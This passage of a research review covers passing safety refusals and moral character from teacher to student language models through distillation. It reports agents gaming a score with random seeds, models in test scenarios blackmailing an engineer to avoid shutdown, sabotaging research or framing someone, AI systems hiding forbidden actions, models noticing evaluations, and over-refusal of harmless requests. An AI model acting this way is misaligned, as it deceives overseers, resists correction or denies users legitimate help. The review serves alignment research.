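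The same project produced 1.5 trillion tokens of dialogue by having GPT-OSS rewrite finished solutions as debates, interviews and lessons. That is about 40 times as much text as in the interactive conversations, but no student model responded to a teacher in any of it.

Setting the teacher to reason less made the interactive conversations longer. When the student reasoned at medium effort, conversations averaged 1.4 to 1.9 turns with a high-effort teacher but 3.3 with a low-effort one. The K2 team hasn't checked whether the student made mistakes in those extra turns or the teacher failed to recognise correct answers. If the teacher was often wrong, some transcripts show a student reconsidering work that was already right.

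## Passing safety behaviour from an older, smaller model to a new one

A successor usually has a larger network, more training data or better training methods, so even before fine-tuning it may have more knowledge than the finished older model. If someone asks how to build a bomb, the older model may have no chemistry to teach the new one, but it can still show the new one when to refuse, and recognising that a request should be refused takes less ability than answering it.

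### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this arrangement at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They hoped the labels would draw out what the large model already knew. They measured success as

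Gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a model at about the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. An extra loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse on predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, a task that is probably closer to judging conduct. Burns's group also warned that the test may be too easy, because GPT-4 was pre-trained on plenty of human-level work, so the abilities it needed may have been easy to draw out.

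Refinements published in 2024 and 2025 often recovered only part of the gap, according to a review in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026). *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported a far higher recovery, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was again to pick the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude agents searching for new methods recovered 0.97 of it in five days.

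The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers caught agents gaming the score, for example by trying random seeds until one did well. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

### Transferring what training changed

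A student trained on a weak teacher's labels has some room to differ from the teacher. On-policy distillation leaves less, because its loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, including the teacher's weaknesses. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3% on AIME'24 to train a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%.

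Their remedy uses two versions of the teacher, from before and after its reinforcement learning. Write q₀ for the earlier version's probabilities and q₁ for the later version's. The score for each token the student writes is

aₙ = ln q₁(yₙ | y₍<ₙ₎, x) − ln q₀(yₙ | y₍<ₙ₎, x)

so the student learns to prefer whatever training made the teacher prefer, while a penalty keeps it close to its own starting point. The same student rose to 63.1%.

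If a teacher opens its reply to the employee with "Sure" 1% of the time, ordinary scoring moves a more careful student towards the cover-up. Suppose the teacher used "Sure" 30% of the time before its own training. A score that compares the teacher's probabilities after and before that training is ln(0.01/0.3), or about −3.4, which moves the student further away from the cover-up.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, add the difference between two small models' logits to those of the student's starting version, and use the result as the teacher. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the average scores were:

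| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.7% | 59.7% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5% | 58.7% |
| Difference between two small models | 51.8% | 60.9% |
| Teacher | 48.8% | 61.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary on-policy distillation performed about equally well. The "weak" teacher was smaller than the student, but reinforcement learning had made it far better at mathematics. When Yu's group used two small models that were both worse than the student, the student's mathematics score rose by only 6 points.

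Park's group gives the teacher a still smaller role. The student learns by reinforcement learning from a program that checks its answers. At each token, the method calculates how the reward would change the student's logits, then amplifies the part of that change that points in the direction the teacher's logits moved during its own training. If the reward would cause no change, the teacher adds nothing, so its limits can't constrain the student. An 8-billion-parameter student matched its 4-billion-parameter teacher with 33–67% fewer updates than reinforcement learning alone needed, and then surpassed the teacher.

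No program can check the reply to the employee, so Park's method would have nothing to enlarge. The other two methods need no checker, but the developer must have kept a copy of the older model from before the relevant training. All three studies tested skills such as mathematics and code, so we do not yet know whether a change in conduct transfers the same way.

### A small model made safe during pre-training

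Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested the transfer of safety behaviour directly, using SafeLM-1.7B as the teacher. Other researchers had pre-trained SafeLM on web text after rephrasing moderately unsafe documents with safer context and turning highly unsafe ones into refusals or educational articles. SafeLM keeps its refusals through later fine-tuning better than models that learn to refuse only after pre-training, but it is much less capable.

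The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size. In the on-policy version, the student wrote replies of up to 256 tokens to prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and the teacher's probabilities corrected it at each token. In the static version, the teacher wrote the replies. Both students also trained on ordinary conversations and examples of safe answers, which made up 30% of the loss. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of SmolLM2 on only those conversations and examples.

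They then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with nothing harmful in it. They measured the attack success rate before and after, averaged over four sets of harmful requests. General ability is the average score on four other tests, taken before the mathematics training:

| | Attack success before | Attack success after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM itself, after the same fine-tuning | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
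| Student without distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Static distillation from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| On-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| On-policy distillation from an ordinary model made safe after pre-training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

The on-policy student kept most of its refusals and didn't pick up SafeLM's weakness in general ability. The last row shows that on-policy training also needed a teacher whose own refusals last. The static student did better than the undistilled student on two of the four sets and worse on the other two, one of which has only about 50 requests, so its result doesn't show that static distillation did harm.

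### Why the first test missed the difference

Before the mathematics training, the two students taught by SafeLM looked almost equally safe. Out of roughly 990 requests, the on-policy student gave about two harmful replies and the static one about four, calculated from the published percentages. After the training, the counts were about 35 and 108. A developer who had tested the students only before the mathematics training would have had no reason to choose the on-policy one, and might have chosen the static one because it is simpler to train.

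The researchers tested each model by always taking its most likely next token, which doesn't show how close it was to choosing another. Suppose a reply to a harmful request can open with only "I", for a refusal, or "Sure", for compliance. One student gives the refusal a probability of 60% and another gives it 98%. Both refuse and get a perfect score. If fine-tuning on mathematics then raises the logit of "Sure" by 1 relative to that of "I", the probability of refusing falls to 36% in the first student, which now complies, and to 95% in the second, which still refuses.

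Shang and colleagues found signs of such a difference at places where the original SmolLM2 had written a harmful word while continuing a harmful prompt. On-policy training had lowered the probability of that word almost as much as in SafeLM, and static training had lowered it far less. However, they chose the five words in their chart because the on-policy student and SafeLM both suppress them strongly, a choice that favours the on-policy student.

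Their explanation is that the static student may have had little practice with its own unsafe openings because it trained on the teacher's text. The on-policy student trained on its own responses. In one of their examples, when asked for tools to scrape email addresses after 250 steps, it apologised and then offered information about popular ones. By step 500 it refused without recommending any. Teacher-written refusals might seldom contain an apology followed by a list of tools, so a student trained on them would get little practice in stopping there.

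A smaller experiment on forgetting gave a similar reversal. The teacher had never seen certain hazardous biology in pre-training, and the 7-billion-parameter student had. A standard method of removing knowledge cut the student's accuracy on hazardous questions to 28.1%, compared with 31.3% for distillation, so it looked better at first. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the scores were 36.3% and 32.0%. (Guessing would give 25%.)

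### Students that split text differently

Shang's group also used SafeLM to teach two larger Llama models, whose tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) differ from the teacher's. The teacher's tokenizer keeps "ammonium" as one token, while the Llama tokenizers split it into "ammon" and "ium". Token scoring compares probabilities position by position, so every comparison after that word would pair different pieces of text.

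An older method, Universal Logit Distillation, pairs tokens by position. It sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and compares the two lists, ignoring which token each probability belongs to. If the teacher gives "I" 90% and "Sure" 10%, and the student gives them the reverse, both sorted lists are 90%, 10%, so the method measures no difference even though the teacher is about to refuse and the student is about to comply.

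The method Shang's group preferred, General On-policy Logit Distillation (GOLD), first groups tokens that cover the same stretch of text. If the student gives "ammon" a probability of 0.2 and then "ium" 0.9, the whole word has a probability of 0.18, which GOLD can compare with the teacher's probability for the single token "ammonium". Within each group, GOLD matches tokens spelled identically in both vocabularies and compares their probabilities directly. It uses the sorted comparison only for tokens without a match. Newer methods, including the one in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), refine the alignment.

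| Student | Training | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | No distillation | 0.55% | 18.74% |
| Llama 3B | Sorted comparison only | 1.05% | 23.58% |
| Llama 3B | GOLD | 1.70% | 11.57% |
| Llama 8B | No distillation | 0.47% | 16.66% |
| Llama 8B | GOLD | 0.44% | 11.86% |

A small teacher can therefore make a larger model from another family more robust, though the gain was smaller than for SmolLM2. General ability was almost unchanged in the 3-billion-parameter student and 2.4 points higher in the 8-billion-parameter one. For the smaller Llama, the test before fine-tuning would have been misleading, because the student that resisted attacks best after fine-tuning had the highest attack success rate before it.

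The protection was also limited against fine-tuning on harmful data. The researchers replaced part of the mathematics data with unsafe questions and answers, then tested SmolLM2 on 500 unsafe questions from the same source. With no harmful data, the attack success rate was 21.4% for the on-policy student and 38.4% for the undistilled one. These rates are higher than the earlier ones because the questions and the judge were different. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards they differed little. SafeLM's rate was still 23.2% with 20% harmful data, so the student had gained only part of its teacher's resistance.

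### Whether the student's own text made the difference

The result fits the idea that a student has to train on its own mistakes, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The on-policy student trained with reverse KL and the static student with forward KL, and in the controlled comparisons on other tasks, the direction of KL mattered more than whether the student or the teacher generated the text. Training two more students, one on its own text with forward KL and one on the teacher's text with reverse KL, would help to separate these effects.

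The direction of the KL divergence may not be the whole explanation. Forward KL also pushes hard against a harmful token when the student gives it a high probability and the teacher doesn't, provided this happens somewhere in the training text. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy safety training worked better with forward KL than with reverse KL. But Liu's group didn't fine-tune its models on anything else afterwards, so the result can't show which direction makes refusals last.

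The comparison between static and on-policy training also comes from a single pair of models. Shang and colleagues report no static student for either Llama model; they compared on-policy distillation only with no distillation there. SafeLM was their only safety-pretrained language teacher, because few such models exist.

The tests also cover only a narrow part of what a developer would want to pass on. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but Shang's group didn't measure how often its students refused harmless requests. The tests also include no requests like the employee's, who wanted help with her report, so a student could refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still bury the correct figures in an appendix.

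### Teaching a model with a copy that has read the policy

If no suitable older model exists, a developer can write a safety policy and use a copy of the new model as the teacher. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this through on-policy self-distillation, in which only the teacher copy receives the policy. A separate strong model writes requests that would violate the policy.

The method trains only on requests where the policy matters. To find them, the model answers each candidate request twice, once with the policy and once without it. The method then measures how much more probability the student assigns to the answer written without the policy than to the one written with it, and keeps the requests with the largest gaps.

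These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered in full:

| | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| Fine-tuning on fixed safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

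Attack success was only about 1 point lower with PolicyAlign than with fine-tuning on fixed answers. PolicyAlign's advantage was larger on harmless requests and general ability, and the two other models tested showed the same pattern. The student was much safer without the policy than the original model was with it. One likely reason is that the teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training.

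The comparison with fixed answers changes more than the training method, because the separate strong model wrote those answers. The static student therefore had to learn another model's way of writing, which could account for some of its lost ability. The choice of requests also mattered. On one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), PolicyAlign blocked 87.6% of attacks with its usual selection of requests and 74.1% with requests chosen at random. Fine-tuning on fixed answers blocked 86.3%.

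Wu and colleagues also tried the method on legal, financial and medical requests. In finance, a judge's average rating of harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.3 to 2.2 on one test. The student still answered 99.3% of harmless requests, compared with 85.6% after fine-tuning on fixed answers. Deciding which of these requests to refuse takes more judgement than refusing bomb recipes. However, all the tests were single exchanges, and the method assumes a clear policy. The employee's case might not be clearly covered by either a rule about honesty or a rule about helping users with their work.

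A self-taught model also depends on what it can already do when prompted, whereas an older model can supply refusals that the new one can't yet produce from a prompt. *SafeSteer* (2026) needs only 100 training examples, but it requires a starting model that can already refuse, which a purely pre-trained model may not be able to do. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures how often a safety prompt turns the model's unsafe answers into safe ones, and uses the results to choose the prompt. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) uses a constitution as the prompt, and first retrains the teacher so that being safe interferes less with how expressively it writes.

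### Late in an unsafe answer

The copy with the policy can still fail if it reads too much of an unsafe answer before it responds. Liu's group let students answer harmful requests for a set number of tokens, then had the teacher, a copy with instructions to refuse, finish the answer. The share of answers that ended safely fell steeply as the student's part grew longer. Teachers lose their ability to guide students in the same way in mathematics, but with harmful requests, the scores late in an answer may teach the student to continue the harmful answer.

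Cutting every answer short isn't ideal either, because students also need practice in staying safe over longer answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student blocked 80.3% of harmful requests after training on answers limited to 32 tokens, 85.1% with a limit of 512 and 82.8% with a limit of 1,024. The group's method, EOPSA, therefore repeats the rescue test every 50 steps and uses the longest limit at which the teacher still succeeds at least 75% of the time. Adjusting the limit alone raised the score to 86.1%, only one point above the best fixed limit.

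A larger gain came from ignoring most of the teacher's scores. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the difference between teacher and student, and roughly half of the difference on those tokens came from style or grammar. EOPSA trains only on tokens where the likely next words suggest a change in safety, such as when the student would write "First" and the teacher would write "But". With the 1.7-billion-parameter student, that left about 7 tokens per example, compared with 654 in ordinary self-distillation.

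Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of harmful requests blocked, then the percentage of harmless requests refused. ThinkSafe is a static method that trains a model on its own safe answers.

| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 54.4 / 0.2 | 71.4 / 1.2 | 45.2 / 1.4 |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5 / 2.6 | 93.0 / 2.8 | 70.4 / 4.2 |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 83.5 / 6.8 | 94.2 / 4.0 | 75.6 / 5.4 |
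| EOPSA | 91.2 / 6.2 | 98.1 / 6.2 | 96.1 / 14.6 |

Ordinary self-distillation was only 1 to 5 points safer than the static method, and it refused more harmless requests. EOPSA was much safer, but with the DeepSeek student it refused harmless requests more than three times as often as ThinkSafe did. PolicyAlign had the opposite result, with the student trained on fixed answers refusing too much. The results may differ because ThinkSafe's fixed answers came from the model itself, while PolicyAlign's came from another model.

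EOPSA kept average reasoning scores within about 1 point of where they started. Neither Liu's group nor Wu's reports how later fine-tuning on harmless data affects the refusals. Shang's student models differed on that test.

The EOPSA students eventually became safer than their teachers, so it might help to replace the teacher with the improved student. Liu's group tried this with ordinary self-distillation, updating the teacher every 100 steps. The share of harmful requests blocked rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but the average reasoning score fell from 60.5% to 55.4%.

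## Passing on character and moral judgement

Answering the employee well takes more judgement than refusing a request for a bomb recipe, because most of what she wants is reasonable. Judgement here means the ability to pick out what matters in a case that no rule or stored example quite covers. Some researchers think a model has to learn it by interacting with others, but most experiments so far have used fixed text.

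### Why conversation might teach judgement

A fixed dataset contains only the cases its writers thought of. Suppose every reply in it tells an employee who made a mistake to own up to her manager. Another user explains that her manager already knows, has told her to keep quiet, and is about to let the client pay an invoice with the wrong total. Advice to tell the manager doesn't help her. A teacher interacting with the student could raise a case like this as soon as the student's answers suggested it was needed.

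A student can also give the right answer for a poor reason. One student might advise the employee to confess because misleading her manager would be wrong, and another because he will probably find out anyway. Their replies could be almost identical, and a filter that checks only the advice would keep both. A teacher can tell them apart by asking what the employee should do if nobody could find out. If a student then offers to help with the cover-up, the teacher can identify which step in the reasoning to correct.

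Working through objections with a teacher might also prepare a student for users who argue cleverly for an exception to a principle. A student that has only copied the principle may have no answer to them. But if the student drops its objection the third time the teacher presses it, it may have been worn down rather than persuaded, and could learn to give way to persistent users as well. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tests for this weakness by arguing against a model's position over several turns, using moral dilemmas that have no obviously correct answer.

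*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that empathy, trust and reciprocity come from taking part in interactions rather than watching them. It contrasts a dry encyclopedia entry on forestry with a lesson from a kind grandfather, who explains the same facts and adds some thoughts about stewardship. The paper calls for developers to build values into pre-training from the first token instead of adding them at the end.

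Aydin and colleagues nevertheless propose training on fixed text. Existing models would rewrite the training data as the experiences of a first-person narrator who talks to teachers, friends and relatives, and the new model would learn to predict these scripts. Nobody would respond to anything the new model itself said. The same was true of the finished solutions that the *K2-Horizon* team had rewritten as debates and lessons. Aydin and colleagues expect that a current model, whose values are easy to subvert, could write the data for a successor that holds the same values more firmly, but they offer no experiment to support this.

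### Putting the reasons in the text

If the student needs the teacher's reasons, the teacher can write them down. Its stored reply to the employee could explain that her manager will make plans using false figures, that this would be wrong even if he never found out, and that the advice would change if he already knew.

There is some evidence that this helps. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025), a Mistral model fine-tuned on moral judgements did better when the training examples also named the underlying moral foundation, a broad concern such as care or fairness.

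A broader training set is a partial answer to the problem of unforeseen cases. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests including more kinds of decisions, such as whether to evade human control, in more contexts. It also warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. Training with a live teacher still requires varied prompts, because in ordinary on-policy distillation the developer chooses them and the teacher sees only the mistakes the student makes in response.

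### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for written reasons. Earlier tests at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper's main comparison used that test and two others, in which a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the wrong action 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

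The researchers fine-tuned it on several fixed datasets:

| Training text | Tokens | Wrong action taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

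The AI behaves well in every example in the second row, yet training on them helped only a little. For the third row, the researchers gave the model that wrote the replies extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed these instructions before training. These replies tended to discuss why the wrong action was wrong, while the earlier ones often just ignored it. Differences in dataset size don't explain the improvement, since a subset of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset gave similar results.

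The advice dataset is the most relevant to the employee. In its conversations, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude advises them. In the tests, by contrast, the model itself faced the dilemma and could act on it with software tools. A student trained on 3 million tokens of advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests had raised test scores without a corresponding improvement on the audit, so a developer relying on the tests would have been falsely reassured.

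Claude Sonnet 4 drafted a reply to each user, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of its constitution and rewrote the reply to fit. Without the rewriting, the replies still gave advice on the right subject, but the model trained on them took the wrong action 19% of the time, hardly less than with no training. The rewriting makes the distinction between static distillation and interaction less clear. The student was another copy of Claude Sonnet 4, so the fixed dataset contained corrected versions of replies much like those the student might have written. However, the student never saw the drafts, and nobody responded to its own answers during training.

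### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories could explain a character's reasons as well as describe its actions, and many were about everyday situations, such as a difficult conversation. None of them targeted blackmail. In a version of the model without the usual safety training, a large mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

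Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from chats. The researchers turned each document into a question from a user and an answer from the assistant, keeping the content nearly the same. Models trained on the original documents recalled more facts and made fewer things up, though the difference was small on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that chat training may teach a model that the assistant habitually invents answers on the subject. Each chat was a single exchange rather than a tutorial, so the result isn't evidence against teaching by dialogue, but it does show that a conversational format isn't automatically better.

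These results come from one company's models and mostly from a few invented scenarios. None of the comparisons included a live teacher, so they can't show whether one would have done better. The results also don't settle how far training on character generalises. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The methods in *Teaching Claude Why* may well have reduced such behaviour, but they did not eliminate it.

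### Learning a character from contrasts

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a method that other developers can use. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one, a candid one devoted to human flourishing, and a saboteur. The students were Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

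A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. Direct Preference Optimization then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own, much as SODA does. The dataset includes the student's text, but the teacher never comments on it.

Next, the student writes about itself, producing 10,000 reflections, such as an encyclopedia entry on its own beliefs, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides. It then trains on all of this text, which adds details that the constitution left out. The conversations were more varied than the reflections, which improved the student's later writing. However, both speakers have the same character, so neither is likely to notice what the other has misunderstood.

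To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues told the student to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it without revealing which. A judge model read the student's reply to an ordinary user and guessed the trait. After 25,000 such choices, the researchers could rank about 150 traits by how strongly the student favoured them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after they had trained on the same constitutions. The trained characters also held up better against attempts to break them than characters set up by a prompt or by adjusting the model's internal activity.

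This test doesn't rely on the student's description of itself. But the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the preferred answers, so it might have been unusually good at recognising its own idea of a trait. The test also measures manner more than decisions. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, poetic and caring students all decline, each in its own style. The employee would welcome a caring manner, but a model with that manner could either report honestly or gently cover something up.

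### A constitution that scores the student

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used a more interactive method to train AI agents to dislike large gambles with money and other resources. The hope is that an agent with bad goals would then accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on an attempt to seize power.

They specified exactly how cautious the agent should be. For a gain of x dollars, its utility is

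u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

and it should choose the option with the higher average utility. A coin flip for $100 is then worth as much as a certain $38, so the agent should prefer a certain $40 to the coin flip. A 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, so it should turn down a certain $5 and gamble. An agent that always plays safe has therefore learned the wrong lesson.

The teacher was a frozen copy of the student, prompted with a constitution that included statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The student answered 960 open-ended prompts on topics such as personal finance and research budgets, and the teacher scored its replies token by token with reverse KL. The main test used choices between two options with numerical probabilities, a format that none of these prompts had.

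For comparison, other students trained on questions in the test format, at low stakes. One group of baselines learned from 1,000 worked answers, in two versions, and another from 600 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers then changed the format. They hid the decision inside a longer task, required the student to act through a software tool, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or removed the list of options. Averaged over these four changes, the best students did as follows on the two Qwen models:

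| | Rate of suitably cautious choices |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 9 and 27 billion parameters, scored by a teacher with a constitution | 0.90 and 0.95 |
| Baselines trained on answers or pairs | 0.46 to 0.57 |

On the two Gemma models, the baselines matched or beat the students with a constitution. When the researchers removed the list of options, baseline students often copied the layout of their training answers but missed the point of them, and staked the whole budget on the gamble.

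The Qwen result is impressive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of interaction. The students scored by a teacher had more varied prompts, a description of a character instead of worked sums, and a score on every token. Variety alone could explain much of the difference. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of unneeded tools to some training conversations made good behaviour generalise faster to their tests. A fairer baseline would train a student on the answers the teacher gave to the same 960 prompts after reading the constitution.

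The two high scores also came from the best of twelve constitutions. On the original test format, the average Qwen student had improved much less than the average Gemma student, so the choice of constitution may have mattered a lot. The four changed formats reward caution, while a separate set of close decisions tests for too much of it. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every one of these decisions. It had picked up the general character but not the right degree of caution, which would take judgement.

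As a side effect of training, all four models more often preferred a smaller reward soon to a larger one later. Judging by its purpose, the constitution did not call for this change. Other tendencies, such as seeking power or wealth, changed less or less consistently, and scores on a broad test of knowledge stayed within 1.5 percentage points of their starting values.

The wording of the constitution had a more useful effect. Statements about character, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures beginning "Whenever a decision touches...". Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that a model learns what sort of agent it is from a statement about character, whereas a procedure applies only to one sort of situation. This agrees with the finding in *Teaching Claude Why* that reasons generalise better than demonstrations,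 and here too the benefit came from what the teacher had read.

### When the constitution is long

The constitutions in these two character-training studies had roughly 8 to 13 statements. A developer's full account of a model's values can be far longer, and a teacher may apply it less strictly than a short one. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a reply broke a rule, first with that rule alone and then with a larger set that contained it.

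In one example, an assistant encourages a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for several weeks without suggesting they see a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as the judge, found that the reply broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked OpenAI's whole specification, which includes that rule. Inconsistencies were nearly always in this lenient direction, and they became more common as the set of rules grew. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did.

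These were verdicts on whole replies, so token scores might behave differently. Still, a teacher given a long constitution could let through a cover-up that it would have caught if given only the rule on honesty. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this risk by showing Claude only the section relevant to each case. But hard cases often involve conflicting rules, such as loyalty to the user and honesty towards her manager, and a teacher that sees one rule at a time could miss the conflict.

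### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared training a student on its multi-turn discussions of moral cases with a teacher to training it on fixed answers from the same teacher. Two papers come closest. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains models to deliberate over conflicts of values, but they negotiate towards an agreement, and other models judge whether they have reached one, even though it could be a bad compromise. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained separately as an "alignment teacher", partly on conversations of up to 32 turns with a simulated user that has no particular insight into ethics.

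Moral cases have no answer key, so the gains from dialogue training on mathematics and puzzles may not carry over.

A useful experiment would give one teacher a single set of cases and train four copies of the same student on equal amounts of text. The first copy would learn from the teacher's answers, and the second from answers with reasons. The third would learn from transcripts of the teacher's discussions with a different student, and the fourth from its own discussions with the teacher. If answers with reasons worked as well as live discussion, developers could avoid running two models together. If the student learned more from its own discussions than from the transcripts, the likely cause would be the teacher's response to its particular mistakes. The experiment would need a test that a student can't pass by repeating what the teacher told it.

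### Telling values from copied answers

On cases like those in training, a student that has learned to avoid misleading people will look the same as one that has memorised "tell your manager". A tester has to find cases where they would behave differently. Some should look unfamiliar but raise the same moral issue, and others should look familiar but raise a different one:

| New request | Student that avoids misleading people | Student that copied the advice |
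|---|---|---|
| A cook wants a menu that hides a change of ingredients from diners with allergies | Warns the diners | May help to hide it |
| The employee wants to leave a private medical appointment out of her report | Helps her | May urge her to disclose it |
| Her manager knows about the error and wants the client kept in the dark | Finds a way for the client to learn of it | May tell her to inform the manager |

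The tester should write these cases after the training data is complete and keep them from the teacher. The prompt should also contain no hints. *MoralReason* (2025), for example, gives the model little besides the scenario when testing whether a trained moral framework carries over to unseen scenarios.

Stable answers are not enough. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. It wrote eight arguments for each prompt, compared them in pairs, and earned a reward for the arguments it judged best. The researchers hoped that practice in arguing well would improve its judgement:

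| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts a user's questionable framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, with more "must" and "should" in its answers and fewer concessions, but its judgement didn't improve. The model rewarded itself rather than learning from an older teacher, but the result is still a warning about training on reasons, since a student can learn to sound as if it has good reasons. The same model changed its verdict even less often, in 2.1% of cases, when the researchers just put four well-chosen examples in its prompt.

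The second row suggests a particularly good test for the employee's case. The tester can have her and her manager describe the report in separate conversations. If the student tells her the omission is harmless but tells him it is a serious breach of trust, the student is agreeing with whoever is speaking.

Small changes to the student's role can also show that it has learned a value too narrowly. A value that depends on the model's name, for example, is unlikely to guide its behaviour everywhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

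Testers should also put the model under pressure, and repeat the tests after fine-tuning it on something unrelated. Retesting after such fine-tuning exposed differences in refusals that earlier tests had missed. Testers should score robustness and good judgement separately. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) reports that moral training made a 27-billion-parameter model more resistant to attacks but lowered its accuracy on an ethics test from 78.0% to about 66.5%.

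Finally, the student may recognise that it is taking a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, though one might expect the reverse. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in practice. A developer can therefore use such tests to compare two ways of teaching, but should be wary of treating a score as a measure of how often the student will mislead people in real use.

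## Unwanted traits that the student takes from its teacher

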